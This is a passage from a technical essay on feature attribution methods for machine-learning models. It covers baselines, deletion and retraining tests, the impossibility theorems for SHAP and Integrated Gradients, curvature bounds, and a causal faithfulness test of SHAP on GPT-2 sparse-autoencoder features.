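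Realistic fill-ins can also fail to remove the evidence. Picard and colleagues consider a network that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. If the tester deletes the snow and uses a generative model to fill the gap, the model will probably put snow back. The network's output for "husky" then stays high, and an attribution that correctly identified the snow gets a poor score. In another of their examples, the generative model reconstructed much the same image after the deletion of two very different sets of pixels, one of them random, and the deletion scores were identical.

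Training a new network on images that contain the fill-in avoids part of the problem. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) replaces the highest-ranked pixels in the dataset's images with average values and retrains the network from scratch. The new network can learn that the fill-in carries no information, so its exact value should matter less. Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and removed the half of the pixels that Spectral Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The retrained network's accuracy was about 30%, lower than for the other methods they tested.

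However, ROAR examines new networks instead of the one the attributions explain. Suppose two features contain the same information and the original network uses only one of them. If the tester removes that feature, a new network can use the other and be just as accurate, so the test would count a correct attribution as a mistake. ROAR depends less on the fill-in because it measures what information the data contain rather than how a given network calculates its output.

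### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also test attributions on models whose workings they know. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of this kind, defines the correct attributions relative to a baseline, zero by default. For $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at (2, 1), the correct attribution relative to zero is (6, 2). Integrated Gradients with the baseline (1, 2) gives (3, −2), which would fail the test although it is correct for that baseline. The same attribution would pass if the tester also used (1, 2) to calculate the correct answer.

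Such a test can find errors that a deletion test misses, though it can't choose the reference. For example, *Back to the Baseline* states that Integrated Gradients from zero gives $\tfrac{1}{2} w_i x_i$ on a linear model, but the correct value is $w_i x_i$. A deletion test would miss this mistake because halving every attribution leaves their order unchanged. Comparing the attributions with the known answer (6, 2) would reveal it.

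A test can distinguish between references without circularity if the right answer comes from outside the function. In Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment, the right answer came from how they had generated the data. Kim and colleagues used boxes people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet photographs, and checked whether the pixel with the highest attribution lay inside the box. Averaged over their networks, it did in 67% of the photographs with Spectral Integrated Gradients and 65% with a method that follows a path of gradually sharper images. This check requires no fill-in, so an analyst could also use it to compare baselines.

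But the boxes show where the object is, and the network may be using something else. For the network that recognises huskies by the snow, an accurate attribution would highlight the background and fail the check. An analyst who chose the baseline by this score would therefore prefer one that hid the network's mistake.

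## What can be inferred about a model from its attributions

Analysts test attributions because they want to draw conclusions from them, such as whether a network relies on snow or whether a higher income would have got an applicant the loan. If the model is linear, attributions support such conclusions fully. When the input and the reference differ in feature $i$, the common formula gives the weight:

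$$w_i = \frac{\phi_i}{x_i - x'_i}.$$

When the lender's applicant at (4, 3) is compared with the one at (5, 2), the attributions are −2 for income and 1 for tenure. The two applicants differ by −1 in income and 1 in tenure, so the weights are 2 and 1. Since the applicant's score is 16, the constant is 16 − 8 − 3 = 5. With one explanation, its reference point and one score, the applicant can work out the score for any income and tenure. For example, an income of 55,000 would raise the applicant's score to 19.

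The applicant needs to know the reference point to infer the model's weights from the attributions. An attribution of −2 for income could mean that income raises the score and the applicant earns less than the reference applicant, or that income lowers the score and the applicant earns more. A feature that equals its reference value receives zero whatever its weight, so its weight stays unknown. The applicant also has to know that the model is linear, which can't be inferred from the attributions.

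### One attribution and opposite behaviour

Take a model with one feature $t$, a reference of 0 and an input of 1. The functions

$$f(t) = t \quad \text{and} \quad g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$$

both rise from 0 to 1 between these points, so every method that satisfies completeness gives $t$ an attribution of 1. At the input, however, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1. A small increase in $t$ raises the output of one model and lowers that of the other.

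Dividing the attribution by $x - x'$ now gives the average slope between the reference and the input. For $g$ that average is 1, although the slope falls from 3 at the reference to −1 at the input. More generally, $t + c\,t(1 - t)$ has an attribution of 1 for every $c$, but its slope at the input is $1 - c$, which can be any number.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* has a similar example, in which a person's score is $2 - (x - 1)^2$. If $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average score is 0, so a person with $x = 1$ has a score of 2 and a Shapley value of 2. This score is the maximum, but the person might conclude from their above-average $x$ and positive attribution that a higher $x$ would bring a higher score.

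A Shapley value of 2 can be defended as the right answer to the question of why this person scores 2 rather than the average of 0. The paper objects that a population may contain nobody with the average output, so the comparison may mean little. It adds that Shapley values don't become advice when the reference is a real person, because they average the effect of changing one feature alone with the effects of changing it after other features have changed. When the lender's score included the term for income and tenure together, the applicant at (4, 3) received −4.5 for income relative to the applicant at (5, 2), but raising the first applicant's income to 5 would add 5 points.

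The gap between a feature's attribution and the effect of changing that feature can be much larger. For a product of independent features with mean zero, the paper shows that every feature receives an equal share of the output. The function $x_1 x_2$ at (10, 0.1) has an output of 1, and each feature receives 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the output by 0.01, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it by 1. The equal split is defensible as a comparison with the average, since the expected output is zero if either value is missing, but it doesn't help someone decide which feature to change.

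### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such ambiguity is general. Its theorems apply to any method with two properties. The first is completeness, where the reference may be a distribution of inputs. The paper calls the second property linearity, though it concerns additive models: if $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, the attribution of feature $j$ must equal the one the method gives for $f_j$ alone. Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties.

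The user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its value $x_j$. Bilodeau and colleagues make two further assumptions:

- At least some of the references have a value of feature $j$ outside this neighbourhood. A black image or a set of training data normally meets this condition.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain functions that show either of the behaviours the user wants to tell apart near $x_j$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

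They describe the user's inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature in a certain way, and the alternative is that it falls in a certain way. The user looks only at the attributions and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are for the least favourable model in the class. The main theorem is

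$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A perfect test would have a specificity and a sensitivity that sum to 2. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin has 0.5 for each, so the sum reaches the limit of 1.

The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same attributions. With an input of 1, a reference of 0 and $\delta = 0.5$, one model could be $t$ everywhere, and the other $2 - t$ above $t = 0.5$ and $3t$ below it, with the two pieces meeting at 1.5. Both models equal 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, so both have an attribution of 1. A network with two ReLU units can compute the second function. If its lower piece ran from 1.5 to $1 - \phi$ at the reference instead of to 0, the attribution would be $\phi$. Any behaviour near the input is therefore compatible with any attribution.

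The theorem limits what attributions can guarantee. Users of SHAP or Integrated Gradients may still usually do better than guessing, because the models that training produces may be simpler than those in the proof. A user who knows that the lender's score never falls as income rises can rule out the second model, but without such knowledge, the attributions alone give no assurance.

People can also build misleading models on purpose. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the unrealistic mixtures of features that SHAP evaluates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

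Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result for the average model, using the functions $a t^n - t$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an input of 1. Their proposition states that the attribution and the slope at the input have different signs for between 25% and 50% of these functions. The proof requires the references to average zero, but the proposition omits this condition. With $n = 2$ and a single reference at 0.9, every stated condition holds, but the signs differ for only about 1% of the functions. They rarely differ because this reference is close to the input, so the attribution depends mostly on the slope there.

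The plain gradient does better on questions about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough distance. Their statement fixes one distance for all models, but the distance has to depend on the model. For any fixed distance, a function can be flat at the input and still rise steeply within that distance, and its gradient at the input is then zero, the same as a constant function's.

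### Experiments on trained networks

To see whether training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues used five datasets of tables, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. Then they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and used the outputs to answer two questions:

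- Does raising the feature lead to a higher output, on average, than lowering it? An applicant who wants a better score needs to know this.
- Does the output vary unusually strongly with the feature? An auditor could ask this about a watermark on an X-ray.

The experiments used 40 thresholds for turning attributions into answers and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate, but didn't summarize the curves with a single number. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On image data, every method was about as good as guessing, so the image experiments can't show that completeness caused the poor results of SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

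The results on the tables partly depend on how the researchers used the attributions. For the first question, they predicted a rise whenever the attribution exceeded the threshold, whether the feature was above or below its reference value. This rule fails even for the lender's linear score. When the reference is the average applicant, an applicant with a below-average income has a negative attribution for income, yet a higher income always raises the score.

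Integrated Gradients with the lowest value of every feature as its reference avoids this mistake, because no input lies below that reference. It generally did better than with the average as its reference, so dividing each attribution by $x_i - x'_i$ might have improved some of the results. This division wouldn't weaken the theorem, since dividing by a known number can't distinguish two models that have the same attribution.

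### Questions that the theorems leave open

The theorems do not apply to simple classes of models, such as linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional Shapley values to future work, though they expect similar results.

The theorems concern behaviour near the input, which attributions from a distant reference do not directly measure. Those attributions measure the difference $f(x) - f(x')$. For both functions in the one-feature example, the attribution of 1 is the amount the output falls if $t$ goes back to 0. The models in the proof are all additive, and on an additive model with a single reference, each attribution is exactly the effect of resetting that feature to its reference value. This effect can therefore be inferred from the attributions even for the models in the proof, where the effect of small changes cannot.

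Interactions can also make it wrong to infer from a Shapley value near zero that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study by Liu and colleagues that made this inference about the effect of eligibility criteria for cancer trials on the survival result. A criterion is either applied or dropped, so it has no nearby values and the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose that applying either of two criteria alone changes the result by 1, but applying both leaves it unchanged. Each criterion adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are zero. Yet when both criteria are applied, dropping either one changes the result by 1.

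Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and a user wants to detect any change of at least 0.01 in the output when the feature rises by up to 0.05. Any such change means that the output differs from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Ten queries at random points in the range will then find a difference with a probability of at least 89%, and a model that ignores the feature will never produce a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels, they estimate that detecting a change with a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

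### Curvature and the distance to the reference

Between linear models, where the weights can be recovered, and unrestricted models, where nothing local can, lie functions that bend only a little. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* has a result for these. For a method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property, it writes the attributions as

$$\phi_i(x, f) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(x_i - x'_i) + \phi_i(x, R),$$

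where $R$ is what remains of $f$ after a first-order Taylor expansion at $x$. If all features lie between 0 and 1, the remainder's attributions have a total length of at most $L d M / 2$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the greatest curvature of $f$, and $L$ limits how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly. On a linear function $M$ is zero and only the common formula is left.

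The paper concludes that the usual axioms are too restrictive, because all methods that satisfy them give results similar to gradient times input. But the first term is gradient times input only if the reference is zero, and the similarity holds only if the curvature is small.

Integrated Gradients also fails the condition on $L$. As $n$ grows, the outputs of the function $\sin(n(x_1 - x_2))/n$ approach those of a model that always outputs zero. But the function's partial derivatives are 1 and −1 everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives (1, −1) for every $n$.

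A simpler argument covers both Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values. Both average slopes at points in the box between the reference and the input, and none of these points is further from the input than the reference is. Therefore

$$\left| \frac{\phi_i}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \right| \le M\, \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

A user who knows a bound on the curvature can reduce the error in the recovered slope by choosing a nearer reference. For example, the function $3t - 2t^2$ has a curvature of 4 and a true slope of −1 at $t = 1$. The recovered slope is 1 from a reference of 0 and −0.8 from a reference of 0.9. But using so close a reference does little to explain why the output is 1 instead of 0.

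A ReLU network has no finite curvature at its kinks, so neither bound applies across them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* suggests smoothing the network first. But as the smoothed network approaches the original, its curvature at the kinks grows without limit, so the bound becomes useless.

As an alternative to the axioms, the paper keeps only linearity and a continuity condition. It starts from functions that equal 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it, because sums of such functions can approximate any continuous model. Once the analyst has chosen attributions for the boxes, the attributions for the model follow as weighted sums of its outputs. In one version for two features between 0 and 1, the attribution of $x_1$ is

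$$\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy,$$

the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second varies. This has a clear meaning, but gives up completeness and the dummy property. For $f = 3x_1$ at $x_1 = 1$, the attributions are 3 and 1.5, even though the model ignores $x_2$. The analyst also still has to make a choice, which now concerns the weights on the model's outputs instead of a reference point.

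### Attributions as local approximations

Another way to interpret an attribution is to treat it as part of a simpler model. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight methods, including Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP (a common way to estimate Shapley values), all approximate the model locally. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. Han and colleagues argue that this gives users a principled basis for choosing a method.

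Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from the reference point to the input. This average is the single number with the smallest mean squared distance from the slopes on the path. For $3t - 2t^2$ between 0 and 1, the average slope is 1, which gives the line $t$. The line matches the function at both ends, but at the input, $t = 1$, the function's slope is $-1$.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply that Han and colleagues showed a mismatch between attributions and model in some neighbourhood for every such method, whereas the impossibility theorems concern a mismatch around the input the user is asking about. The two results are compatible, because an approximation over a neighbourhood that extends to a distant reference can be poor close to the input. Reading attributions as approximations is therefore useful only if the user knows which neighbourhood the method used and has a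 question about that neighbourhood.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation gives no tangible information about a complex model unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. It also argues that current methods would probably not be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act. For methods that satisfy completeness, "no tangible information" is slightly too strong, since the attributions sum to a difference between two outputs. But a user would still need the developer's assertion to draw conclusions about other inputs, and a regulator would need some way to check that assertion.

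### A causal test inside a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests whether attributions reveal which internal features influence a language model. The researchers gave film reviews to GPT-2 Small and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as mostly inactive features, in this case 32,768 of them. Ideally, these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Two classifiers, called probes, then predicted from the features whether a review was positive. The linear probe was 76.1% accurate, and the other, a small network with 32 ReLU units and 116 selected features, was 73.5% accurate.

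On the linear probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times $x - x'$ agreed to within 0.000001, as the formula requires. They diverged on the small network, where the rank correlation between the sizes of their attributions was 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and the gradient method, 0.62 for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and the gradient method. Some of this divergence comes from the reference points, because SHAP compared each review with 100 others while Integrated Gradients started from the average of those 100.

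For the causal test, the researchers raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They compared these changes with each feature's average attribution over 2,000 reviews. The table gives the rank correlations over the 116 features, and asterisks mark those that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

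| Score for each feature | Correlation with the size of the change | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small network, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small network, Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Small network, gradient times $x - x'$ | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Even the significant correlations are modest, and none remained significant when the researchers repeated the test with ten random selections of 20 features. They conclude that agreement between attribution methods isn't evidence that the methods identify causes.

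The reference point explains much of the failure to predict direction. On the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 reviews and its mean in the 100 reference reviews. Both samples came from the same collection, so this difference is due to chance, and the average attribution can be positive or negative whatever the sign of the weight. The lender would have the same problem if it averaged all applicants' attributions relative to the average applicant, because every feature's average would be zero. The probe's weights don't depend on the reference point, and they predicted direction best.

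Attributions for individual reviews indicated direction somewhat better than the averages did. When the researchers switched off features that were active in a review, the correlation was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the small network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averages. These correlations are still weak, but the attributions explain the probes, while the test measures GPT-2's own output. The attributions are exact for the linear probe, but GPT-2 may not use the features the way a separately trained probe does, and an attribution for the probe can't show that.

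The researchers also edited reviews so that they knew what had changed. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral review, the attributions scored 0.79 at separating features whose activation had changed from other features (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted a review's only sentiment word, the score was 0.52.

For attributions of individual reviews, this resembles the case of the black pixel. Most features are usually inactive, so a feature that the deletion switches off ends up close to its reference value and receives little attribution. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average attributions also failed on deletions. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. They did not use the original review as the reference because the attributions would then be proportional to the changes they were supposed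 to detect, making the test circular. However, someone who wants to know how the deletion affected the probe's prediction does need to compare against the original review.
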